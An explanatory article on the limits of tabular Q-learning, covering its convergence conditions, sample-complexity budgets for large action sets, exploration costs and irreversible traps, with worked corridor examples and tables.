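# Why tabular Q-learning fails when actions are nearly unlimited and decisions cannot be repeated

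## What Q-learning does and what its guarantee requires

Q-learning is a way for a computer program to learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation. It is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) receives numerical rewards for its actions and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Chris Watkins introduced the method in his Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), which sketches a proof that it eventually finds the best behaviour. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gives the full proof.

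Q-learning in its original form keeps a table of estimates, with one entry for every combination of a situation and an action. The proof applies to that form, and only if the agent keeps trying every combination forever. This requirement is harmless in a small maze, but it becomes a serious obstacle when the agent has billions of actions to choose from or when the decision that matters comes only once.

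### A corridor with two doors

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of three squares in a row, A, B and C. The squares are the *states*, the situations the agent can be in. In each state the agent has two *actions*, left and right. Going through the door to the left of A gives a reward of 1, and going through the door to the right of C gives 10. Either one ends the run. Every other move gives no reward. The agent starts in A and has no information about where the moves lead or what rewards they give.

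A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Here, the best policy is "always go right". To compare policies, Q-learning discounts later rewards. It multiplies a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, going right from A is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, since the reward comes two steps after the first move.

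The *Q-value* of a state-action pair is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and acts as well as possible afterwards. Going left from B has a Q-value of 7.29, because the agent can still turn round in A and walk to the good door, but it gets there later. An agent that knew all six Q-values would not need a map of the corridor, because it could look up its current state and take the action with the larger Q-value.

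Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the entry moves from its old value towards the target in square brackets. The target contains another entry of the table, so the method updates one estimate towards another, which is called *bootstrapping*.

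Suppose every entry starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent happens to walk right three times. The steps from A to B and from B to C each have a target of 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so their entries stay at zero. The step through the door has a target of 10, so the entry for going right in C becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.

On a second run, the step from B to C has a target of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the entry for going right in B moves from 0 to 2.25. The agent has not yet collected a reward in B, so the 2.25 comes entirely from the estimate for C. The last step then moves the entry for C from 5 to 7.5. A third run gives A its first non-zero entry, 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.25, or about 1.01.

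| State and action | Start | After run 1 | After run 2 | After run 3 | True Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 8.1 |
| B, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.29 |
| B, right | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| C, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| C, right | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |

With each run, the effect of the reward of 10 behind the right-hand door reaches one square further back. After nine updates, all from steps to the right, the three entries for going left still hold their initial zeros, some of which are badly wrong. The method is *tabular*, meaning that a trial of one state-action pair directly changes only that pair's entry.

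The update's target uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there. Q-learning therefore estimates the values of the best policy even while the agent follows a worse one. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) note in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that the agent can even act at random, provided it experiences every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan also allow each step to start somewhere unrelated to where the last one ended.

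### The theorem and its conditions

Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry of the table converges to the true Q-value with probability 1, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
- The average reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and they do not drift over time.
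- The rewards are bounded: no single reward exceeds some fixed size.
- The discount factor is below 1. (They sketch an extension to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end.)
- The learning rates lie between 0 and 1. For each pair separately, the rates used on its successive trials have an infinite sum, and their squares have a finite sum.

The conditions still describe well what the method needs, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists essentially the same ones.

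The last item requires the agent to try every pair infinitely many times. A pair adds a term to its sum only when the agent tries it, and no term exceeds 1. If the agent tries a pair a million times and then stops, the sum is at most a million, not infinite. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) point out this requirement in a remark in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*.

The learning rates must have an infinite sum so that the influence of the initial guess shrinks to zero. Each update multiplies the weight of that guess by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. With a rate of 1/(k+1) on the k-th trial, the sum is infinite, and the weight falls to 1% after 99 trials and keeps shrinking towards zero. With rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum is only 1, and the weight never falls below about 29%, however many trials there are.

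The finite sum of squares deals with noise. If the reward behind a door varied at random, a constant rate of 0.5 would give the latest payment half the weight every time, and the entry would never settle. (The corridor gets away with a constant rate because nothing in it is random.)

The 1992 theorem is easiest to satisfy when the learning rate for each state-action pair depends on how many times that pair has been tried. Many implementations use one shared rate that shrinks as total time passes, and then trying every pair infinitely often may not be enough to meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose the shared rate at time t is 1/(t+2) and the agent tries some pair only at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It tries the pair infinitely often, but the rates on those occasions have a finite sum, and the theorem requires an infinite one.

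Zhang (2025) proved the shared-clock version in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* and verified the proof with the Lean 4 proof checker. The theorem assumes a finite problem and an agent that follows one fixed policy, under which every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other. Every pair then recurs at a steady long-run frequency, which is enough to make the sums infinite. This reachability requirement also means that the theorem does not apply to a world with a point of no return.

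### The proof as a card game

The idea behind the 1992 proof is worth following, because it makes visible what happens to a pair with too few trials.

Each step of the agent's experience can be recorded on a card that lists the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate used. Watkins and Dayan call one such step an "episode", a word that now usually means a whole run of the task. The cards form a stack in order, with the newest on top. The bottom card holds the initial table.

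Now a player tries to walk the corridor using only the deck. After choosing action a in state s, the player discards cards from the top until one shows s and a, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written on it, and continues with the cards underneath. On tails, the player discards that card too and keeps searching. If the player reaches the bottom card, they collect the initial entry for s and a, and the game ends.

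After the three runs above, the deck holds three cards for going right in C, each with a reward of 10 and a fair coin. The player misses all three with probability 1/8 and otherwise collects 10. Going right in C is therefore worth 7/8 × 10 = 8.75, the value in the table.

With n cards in the deck, the player's best expected return from each choice equals its table entry after n updates. We can show this by adding one card at a time to the top of the deck. If the new card does not match the player's choice, it changes nothing, just as an update leaves the other entries alone. If it matches, then with probability α the player gets the card's reward plus the discounted value of the next state, played with the deck beneath it, and with probability 1 − α the player continues with the deck beneath it. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the update rule.

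The remaining step is to show that the card game comes to resemble the real corridor. Discounting makes rewards in the distant future negligible, so only a finite number of moves matters. If every state-action pair keeps recurring in the deck and the learning rates are suitable, a player who starts high enough will almost never get near the bottom within that many moves. Drawing a card high in the deck amounts to sampling from a long record of real outcomes, so the game's probabilities and average rewards approach the real ones. The game's best values, which are the table entries, therefore approach the best values in the real corridor.

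A player in C who chooses left finds no matching card, so the search reaches the bottom of the deck and returns the initial guess of zero. For any state-action pair that has never been tried, the algorithm's estimate is still the initial value the programmer set.

### How strong the condition is

Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that infinitely many trials of every state-action pair "may be considered a strong condition", but wrote that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition in the random environments their theorem covers.

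The reason is that after finitely many noisy payments from a door, its true average could always be somewhat higher than the observed one. An agent that stops trying the door for good may therefore have abandoned the best option. The remark has two limits that matter to anyone looking for an alternative. It concerns a guarantee of exact optimality, whereas useful estimates need only finitely many trials, though sometimes a great many. It also concerns a learner that doesn't know in advance how pairs relate to one another. Without noise, one trial of each pair could reveal everything, but such a learner still could not skip any pair.

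Replaying old records does not satisfy the condition either. An agent can store its steps and run the update on each of them repeatedly, but Watkins and Dayan observe that endless replay converges to the best actions for the sample of outcomes the agent recorded. If that sample is small and unrepresentative, those actions can be wrong for the real environment.

The guarantee requires the values to be stored in a look-up table. Watkins and Dayan warn, citing the 1989 thesis, that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are represented in another way. Replacing the table with a formula that has fewer parameters lets one trial update the values of many state-action pairs, but the theorem no longer applies.

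Finiteness also matters. In *On the instability of local learning algorithms*, Ayesta, Foss and colleagues (2025) studied a system with two queues of jobs, where the state is the pair of queue lengths and can grow without limit. The agent has two actions, one of which keeps the queues under control if used consistently. But the table holds only initial values for states it has never visited, so the agent mixes the actions in the same proportions in every new state. The researchers proved that if this mixture tends to lengthen both queues, then under certain further conditions the queues can keep growing forever. The agent keeps reaching new states, where what it learned in the old ones is of no use. In one of their examples, this happens even though either action would keep the queues under control if used alone.

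### Exploring, starting over and paying for it

The theorem does not specify how the agent should make all these trials. *Exploration* means taking actions to learn about them, rather than because they look best now. An agent that never explores can get stuck at once. Suppose its first move in the corridor is left, through the poor door. The entry for going left in A rises to 0.5 while every other entry stays at zero. Left now looks best in A, so the agent goes left on every later run. The entry climbs towards its correct value of 1, and the agent never discovers the reward of 10.

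The usual remedy is *epsilon-greedy* choice, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the best-looking one 95% of the time, because half of its random choices also select that action. Singh and colleagues showed that the guarantee still holds if ε shrinks to zero slowly enough. One schedule that works is ε = c/n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent then takes the best-looking action more and more often but never stops making random choices.

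Random choices do become very rare. With c = 0.5, the first thousand visits to a state include fewer than four of them on average, and doubling that number takes about 1.8 million visits. The schedule meets the conditions of the theorem, which guarantees convergence only in the limit and doesn't bound how many visits it takes.

An agent that does not explore loses the guarantee, but it can still succeed. Singh and colleagues list several successes for purely greedy learners, including the best backgammon program of the time and systems for controlling lifts and scheduling space shuttle work. Their proofs, however, assume that every state can be reached from every other. Epsilon-greedy choice cannot make up for a failure of this assumption, because the agent can try a random action in a state only if it gets back to that state.

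In the corridor, the agent gets back to A because somebody puts it there. An *episode*, in the modern sense, is one run of the task, and a *reset* returns the agent to the start for another try. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary practice relies heavily on resets. Typical implementations run thousands or millions of trials, and the environment usually resets every 100 to 1,000 steps. A reset takes almost no effort in a simulator, but when a robot is learning to close a door, somebody has to open the door again each time.

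The 1992 theorem also doesn't account for the reward an agent loses during all these trials. *Regret* measures this loss over the whole of learning, compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a mentor's policy as the reference, and compares the agent with the mentor from the same starting state. Researchers generally want regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step goes to zero.

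An agent's Q-table can converge while its regret keeps growing. In the corridor example, with undiscounted rewards and regret measured against always going right, each run that ends at the poor door adds 9 to the regret. Even with a perfect table, an agent that keeps ε at 0.1 leaves by the poor door in about 5% of its runs. It loses roughly 470 units of reward over a thousand runs, and the loss continues at the same rate for as long as the agent operates.

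### Two ways to run out of trials

The condition can fail because there are too many pairs. If the right-hand door instead opens to a ten-digit code, C has ten billion actions. The problem is still finite, so the theorem still applies. But at one code per second, the agent needs about 317 years to try every code once, and a rejected code changes only its own entry in the table. With infinitely many states, as in the queues of Ayesta and colleagues, the formal guarantee no longer applies.

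The guarantee can also fail because the agent can try a pair only once. If the original corridor, with its six pairs, has no reset and both doors lock behind the agent, the entry for the door it takes receives one update and the entry for the other door receives none. Learning rates cannot sum to infinity over a single update, whatever the size of the table or the speed of the computer. Exploration also becomes risky, since a random move meant to gather information may itself be the mistake that the agent cannot undo.

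A state-action pair can also be unrepeatable for a milder reason. Plaut and colleagues argue that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. A driver meets many similar junctions, but never the same one with the same cars in the same places. A table that treats each of these as a separate state will be enormous, and almost every entry will get at most one trial, even if every action is harmless. An agent could address both problems by applying what it learned at similar junctions. When an action can't be undone, however, similar experience helps only if the agent has it before it acts.

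## First check: can the available experience fill the table?

Because no agent can run infinitely many trials, a practical goal is to bring every entry in its table within a chosen error of the true Q-value. The number of steps this takes depends mainly on how many state-action pairs there are and how rarely the agent visits the rarest of them. An agent can often gather enough experience for a table with a few thousand pairs, but usually not for one with a million actions in every state.

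### The budget, symbol by symbol

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that an agent learning from one unbroken stream of experience very probably reaches this goal after about

1/(μmin(1−γ)⁴ε²) + tmix/(μmin(1−γ)) steps.

The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a fixed policy for collecting the experience, and a well-chosen constant learning rate. The part with ε is the accuracy term, and the part with tmix is the mixing term.

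Here ε is the largest error allowed in any entry. It is not the ε of epsilon-greedy choice, which this section calls the exploration rate. With rewards of at most 1, no Q-value exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, so ε = 0.1 allows an error of at most 1% of the full range. Halving ε quadruples the accuracy term, as it usually does when averaging noisy measurements.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter after discounting. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The accuracy term contains the fourth power of this horizon, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the term 10,000 times larger.

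Whether the available experience is enough usually depends on μmin, the smallest share of steps the agent would spend on any state-action pair if it followed its policy forever. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and perfectly even visits, μmin is 1/10,000. Uneven visits make it smaller, so 1/μmin is never less than the number of pairs. A single rare situation can determine how much experience the agent needs. If a machine fault occurs once in a million steps and the agent then picks evenly among 10 actions, μmin is at most one in ten million, even if the table has only a hundred entries.

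The mixing time, tmix, is the number of steps after which the agent's starting point hardly matters. Formally, it is the number of steps needed for the probabilities of being at each pair to come within 1/4 of the long-run shares in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions. The mixing time is long if, for example, the agent rarely uses the door between two rooms, because after thousands of steps it is probably still in the room where it began.

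The theorem also assumes *uniform ergodicity*, which means that from any start, the process approaches the same long-run shares at a geometric rate. If the agent can reach a point from which it can never return to some pairs, those pairs have a long-run share of zero, so μmin is zero and the budget is infinite.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains where the formula comes from. If a simulator lets the agent update every entry once per round, Q-learning needs about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) rounds. An agent on a single stream has to wait for each pair to come up, so a round takes it about 1/μmin steps. Multiplying the number of rounds by the steps per round gives the accuracy term. The mixing term is the time it takes for visits to become regular enough for this comparison to hold. It is the larger term only if tmix exceeds 1/((1−γ)³ε²), which is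 100,000 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

Mixing time is a slightly wrong measure of that start-up time. An agent that switches between two rooms on almost every step mixes very slowly, because an observer who knows where it started can guess its room from whether the step count is odd or even. Yet the agent still visits every state-action pair promptly. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Peng, 2026) replaces the mixing term with a hitting time, the longest expected wait to get from one pair to another when the process runs backwards. In one alternating example, the hitting time stays at 4 steps however long the mixing time becomes.

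### A worked example

This example assumes 1,000 states, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, even visits and fast mixing. The accuracy term is then 10⁴ × 10⁴ × 10², or 10¹⁰ steps, with 10 actions per state, and 10¹⁵ steps with a million. The table below converts these counts into time at 1,000 steps a second and adds two reference points, explained below it.

| | 10 actions per state | 1,000,000 actions per state |
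|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | 10⁴ | 10⁹ |
| Trying every pair at least once | 98 seconds | 8 months |
| Best possible method, with a simulator | 12 days | 3,200 years |
| Q-learning on one stream | 116 days | 32,000 years |

The row for trying every pair once is a lower bound. If each step visits one of n pairs at random, covering all of them takes about n(ln n + 0.58) steps on average, because the last few pairs take longest to reach. Without noise, that much experience could be enough. The bottom row is a worst-case estimate with noise. Most real problems should fall between the two, which is a wide range for 10 actions.

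A table with a billion four-byte entries takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, but the available experience is far too limited to fill it.

The simulator row uses a limit that applies to every method. Chen and colleagues show that no algorithm can reliably get accurate Q-values, or a near-optimal policy, for all problems with S states and A actions from fewer than about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, even when a simulator supplies samples of any state-action pair on request. Methods that first estimate the environment's probabilities and then plan with them reach this limit. Plain Q-learning with the same simulator needs about 1/(1−γ) times as many samples, because taking a maximum over noisy estimates favours the ones that happen to be too high. Replacing Q-learning with the best tabular method reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 10 in this example, but that number still grows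 in proportion to SA, the number of pairs.

A small example from Chen and colleagues shows why one pair needs so many samples. A machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down, after which it earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, a machine that survives each step with probability 96.30% is worth 7.5, and one that survives with probability 96.74% is worth about 7.73. Estimating the value to within 0.1 requires telling these two machines apart, which takes about 12,000 observations for 90% reliability. The limit without its constants gives 100,000 per pair, about eight times too many in this example, so the times in the table may also be too high.

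### When the estimate is too pessimistic or too optimistic

The accuracy term cannot be improved much for Q-learning itself. Chen and colleagues report a matching lower bound, meaning that on some problems the algorithm needs that many steps, up to logarithmic factors. Peng adds that this result covers constant learning rates and large samples.

Peng also proved a simpler lower bound that holds for any learning rates between 0 and 1. In a two-state problem where every true Q-value equals the maximum, 1/(1−γ), an entry that starts at zero keeps the largest possible error until the agent first visits it. If the hitting time is h, the chance that some entry is still unvisited after h/8 steps is at least 37%.

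With a poorly chosen learning rate, Q-learning can need far more trials than the formula suggests. For example, if a single state has one action that always gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, its Q-value is 10 when γ = 0.9. With a constant rate of 0.5, an entry that starts at zero reaches 9 after 45 trials. With a rate of 1/(k+1) on the k-th trial, which satisfies the 1992 theorem, it needs more than ten billion trials, even though nothing is random. The k-th update at this rate multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1/(k+1), so halving the error takes about 2¹⁰ times as many trials. The same factor, 2 to the power 1/(1−γ), appears in a 2003 bound for such rates that Li and colleagues list.

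The assumption of a fixed policy is also optimistic, because most agents change their policy as they learn and try unpromising actions less and less. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) studies an agent that mixes uniformly random choices with a smooth preference for actions that look good. The number of steps still grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, but it depends more heavily on how much the agent explores. Each action is guaranteed only a share of the agent's choices equal to the exploration rate divided by the number of actions. With an exploration rate of 0.1, an action that looks bad may be tried only a tenth as often as it would be under an even split, which turns the 116 days in the table into about three years. Nanda and Chen knew of no finite-time analysis of exact epsilon-greedy choice, so the formula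 is only an unproven guide for that method.

However, the formula gives the experience needed to make every entry accurate, and an agent can act well with less. In the corridor, the agent had the right policy after three runs, although all its entries for going left were still zero. A problem that fails this check may therefore still be learnable if good actions are common or something guides the agent towards them.

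### How actions multiply

Large action sets usually come from combining small ones. If a machine has d joints and each has k settings, there are k^d joint actions. If an action is a text of L words from a vocabulary of V words, there are V^L possible actions. Each extra joint or word multiplies the total.

*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints. Even if each joint can only push one way, push the other way or do nothing, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. With ten settings per joint, there are ten million. For text games, in which the player types commands, *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2020) counts 240 billion four-word commands from a vocabulary of 700 words. It suggests that perhaps a hundred of these make sense at a given moment, but an empty table doesn't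 show which. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of choices at each step of that strategy game at about 10²⁶.

| Task | Actions | Time to try each once in one state, at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-joint arm, three settings each | 2,187 | 2 seconds |
| Four-word commands in a text game | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 7.6 years |
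| StarCraft II | about 10²⁶ | about 3 × 10¹⁵ years |

These times are for a single state. The number of states grows in the same way, so 20 sensor readings with ten levels each give 10²⁰ states.

### Why unrelated actions cost about one trial each

If the actions are unrelated, even a better algorithm can't find the right one without trying most of them, as a short proof shows.

The door with a ten-digit code has K possible codes, and the correct one was chosen at random. Entering it gives a reward of 1, and any other code gives 0. Every trial returns 0 until the algorithm enters the correct code, so the order in which it tries codes can't depend on which one is correct. This is true even if the algorithm uses random numbers, because they could all be drawn in advance. The correct code is equally likely to be any of the K codes, so n trials include it with probability at most n/K. A final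 guess adds at most 1/K. To succeed 90% of the time with ten billion codes, any algorithm needs about nine billion trials.

The argument applies to any algorithm. Even a neural network with unlimited computing power could do no better than trying codes from a list, because a failed code rules out only itself. If the lock instead clicked whenever one digit was right, the agent could find the digits separately in at most 100 trials. Factored action sets exploit this kind of structure.

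Noisy rewards increase the number of samples needed. *Nearly Optimal Sampling Algorithms for Combinatorial Pure Exploration* (2017) considers K actions whose average rewards are either all zero or all zero except for one, which averages Δ. Any algorithm that reliably tells these cases apart needs on the order of K/Δ² samples. For a million actions and Δ = 0.1, that is around a hundred million samples in a single state. Chen and colleagues use the same approach to prove their limit for all methods. They construct a family of worlds in which one action in one state is slightly better than it is in the other worlds, and the learner has to find out which.

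### What similarity between actions buys

A continuous range contains infinitely many actions, but nearby ones usually have similar effects. Turning a valve to 41%, for example, usually does much the same as turning it to 40%. Suppose the reward changes by at most 0.01 per percentage point. If the agent divides the valve's range into ten equal cells and tries the middle of each, every possible setting is within 5 percentage points of one it has tried. Ten trials are therefore enough to find a setting whose reward is within 0.05 of the best possible.

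With two valves, the same accuracy takes a grid of 100 cells, assuming that the larger of the two turns limits the change in reward. Seven valves take ten million cells, and twenty take 10²⁰. If the rewards are noisy, each cell also needs on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 trials. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes 100 cells for one valve and 10¹⁴ for seven.

A cleverer search can't avoid this growth in general. The reward could be flat everywhere except for a small peak inside a single cell. Trials in the other cells don't show where the peak is, so the cells are like the unrelated codes on the keypad. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) bases its lower bound on this idea, hiding the best action at random in one of n small regions. It also points out that no single problem can be hard for every algorithm, since some algorithm will happen to look in the right place first. The bound applies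 to a learner that knows only how fast rewards can change. A designer who also knows, for instance, that the reward has one broad hill can do much better.

### Estimating the budget for a new problem

1. Count the pairs. List the states and actions after any rounding into cells, and multiply. Include every combination of settings that the agent could actually choose.

2. Estimate μmin. Run the policy that will collect the data and count the visits to each pair. If some pair has no visits after n steps, its share is probably below 3/n, provided that visits are roughly independent. The true value could be much smaller. Peng describes a way to put such a count to use: spend the first half of the budget counting, then set a constant learning rate from the smallest count and learn from zero in the second half. This achieves the same budget without knowing μmin in advance.

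3. Choose γ and ε after scaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If ε is less than half the gap between the best action and the next best, the largest entry is sure to belong to the best action. A task judged by its long-run average reward has no γ to put into the formula. Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, analyse that case and show that each pair generally needs its own learning rate, based on its own number of visits.

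4. Calculate the floor, n(ln n + 0.58) steps for n pairs, and the accuracy term, 1/(μmin(1−γ)⁴ε²). Add the mixing term if the agent tends to stay in one part of the environment for a long time.

5. Divide by the number of steps per second, and allow for resets. If the floor alone is more than the time available, a plain table will leave entries blank and the agent needs some way to avoid trying everything. If the accuracy term fits, the table is a reasonable choice. If the available time lies between the two, test a smaller version of the problem and see how the learning time grows as states and actions are added.

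Suppose the seven-joint arm has three settings per joint and 1,000 states, which gives about 2.2 million state-action pairs, and takes ten actions a second. Even if every visit is equally likely to land on any pair, trying each pair at least once takes an average of 38 days of continuous operation. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the accuracy term comes to about 7,000 years.

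## Second check: can a wrong choice be recovered from?

Trial and error can fail even on a problem that easily passes the first check, such as the small corridor when both doors lock behind the agent.

An agent can lack a useful second try because it has fallen into a trap, because the same situation never recurs, or because a rare event decides most of the outcome. People often confuse these problems, partly because they can occur together. A fatal car crash, for example, is rare and irreversible, and it happens in traffic that never forms quite the same pattern twice. But each problem damages the table in a different way, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

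| Problem | Example | What goes wrong in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Trap | A robot falls down a stairwell | The lesson arrives after the agent could have used it |
| Situation that never recurs exactly | An agent answers one customer's email | The agent never returns to the entry it has just updated |
| Rare decisive event | A valve that usually works fails once in 10,000 uses | The entry averages outcomes that don't yet include the most important one |

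### What a trap does to the table

An irreversible action is one whose effect no later action can undo. Many such actions are harmless. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) describes a problem with two states. The first gives a reward of slightly less than 1 per step, and from there the agent can move to the second, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The agent can't go back, but this does no harm because the second state gives the higher reward.

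A trap is a state, or set of states, from which the agent can never get back to the reward it could have had. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap in terms of regret, which must grow at least in proportion to time once the agent is inside.

Bootstrapping makes traps particularly hard for Q-learning to recognize. Suppose a robot at the top of a stairwell uses γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.5 and a table with every entry set to 10 to encourage exploration. It steps forward, receives no reward and lands at the bottom, where every action gives 0 forever. The target for the step is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the entry for stepping forward drops from 10 to 9.5, even though its true value is 0.

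The robot never leaves the bottom of the stairs, where repeated rewards of zero pull the entries for that state towards zero. The entry for stepping forward stays at 9.5 because the robot never takes that step again. A large penalty for the fall would correct the entry immediately, but the robot would still be stuck at the bottom.

Discounting can also hide a trap whose effects are delayed. If an action reduces the agent's reward by 1 per step forever, starting 100 steps from now, the discounted loss at γ = 0.9 is 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 10, or about 0.0003. Even with a perfectly accurate table, the agent would choose this action if it gave 0.001 more reward today.

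### The two-world argument

No learning algorithm can guarantee to avoid traps in an unknown world. The proof needs only two worlds and one decision.

In World 1, action a leads to a reward of 1 on every step forever, and action b leads to 0 forever. World 2 is the same with the two actions swapped. The learner doesn't know which world it is in, and its first choice is final.

Before that choice, the learner has observed nothing that differs between the worlds, so it chooses a with the same probability p in both. The best policy collects a total reward of T over T steps in either world. The learner's expected regret is (1 − p)T in World 1 and pT in World 2. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more.

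Choosing by a fair coin gives a regret of T/2 in both worlds, while always choosing action *a* gives a regret of 0 in one and T in the other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents this example and credits it to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Waiting doesn't help unless it brings information. Suppose a third action lets the learner stay where it is and earn 0.5 per step in each world. Committing to a or b earns it 1 per step in one world and 0 in the other, so whether it waits or commits, its rewards across the two worlds add up to 1 per step. The best policies' rewards add up to 2 per step, so the learner's two regrets still add up to T however long it waits.

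The argument holds for a table of any size, a neural network, or any other method. A learner can avoid the problem only if it has evidence that distinguishes the worlds before it chooses. Kosoy concludes that overcoming the problem requires prior knowledge about the environment, which a person can either write into the algorithm or supply while it learns.

However, the argument concerns a guarantee that holds in both worlds. Without one, an irreversible choice can still be better than a guess. If a designer has good reason to think World 1 is 99% likely, choosing action a gives an expected regret of only T/100. This regret still grows with time, but the risk may be acceptable.

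### What random exploration costs

An epsilon-greedy agent takes some of its actions at random, so we can calculate its chance of survival. Suppose it has ten actions in every state, one of them fatal, and an exploration rate of 0.05. Suppose also that it never rates the fatal action highest. The agent then has a 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005 chance of dying on each step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

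| Exploration rate | Half of agents are dead after | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps | Chance of surviving 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 140 steps | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 0.01 | about 690 steps | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | about 6,900 steps | 90% | 37% |

Making fatal actions less common only delays the agent's likely death. If a fatal action is available at one step in a hundred, the agent's chance of survival falls to 0.7% after 100,000 steps instead of 1,000. At ten steps a second, that takes less than three hours.

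Reducing the exploration rate over time helps more, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. With the schedule 0.5/n, where n is the number of visits to the current state, an agent that keeps returning to one such state has a 69% chance of surviving a thousand visits and a 49% chance of surviving a million. With ten such states, each visited a thousand times, its chance of survival is about 2%. This chance keeps falling towards zero as visits continue, because the probabilities of a fatal choice add up to infinity.

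A schedule that shrinks fast enough to make this sum finite leaves the agent some chance of living forever. But an agent that lives forever never tries the fatal actions, and the 1992 theorem requires infinitely many trials of every state-action pair. So in a world with a fatal action, no schedule can meet that requirement and also keep the agent alive. Kosoy makes a similar point about algorithms that achieve low regret, measured episode by episode, in sufficiently broad classes of environments. These algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter.

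Turning off exploration doesn't make the agent safe either, because its first choice in any new state is still a guess. If one action in ten is fatal, the agent has only a 35% chance of surviving its first choices in ten new states.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result that applies well beyond random exploration. It covers any agent whose expected future reward is guaranteed to approach the best available from wherever the agent is, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. For such an agent, any given event, including the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or eventually become inaccessible to the agent. The paper calls an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of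 its freedom to act before it became unable to do so.

The proof supposes that the agent tries some course of action only n times and then stops. Some other environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal rewards forever after one more try. An agent whose guarantee covers every environment must account for that one, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after each further try, so the agent tries every course of action infinitely often. If one of them has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever.

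The weak point is the demand for success in every computable environment, including very implausible ones. An agent that weighs environments by how likely they are can decide that another experiment isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, although such an agent loses the guarantee.

### The assumptions that rule traps out

Many learning algorithms have proofs of low regret, but all of those proofs need an assumption that excludes the two-world problem. Before relying on such a proof, a reader should check whether its assumption holds.

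**Resets.** If something returns the agent to the start after every run, no mistake lasts longer than one run. This assumption ignores who returns the agent and how much work that takes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people could reasonably step in every few hours or days, or once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, which is far less often than in the usual experiments. Resets also work only if the damage can be repaired, so they can't help when a patient dies during surgery.

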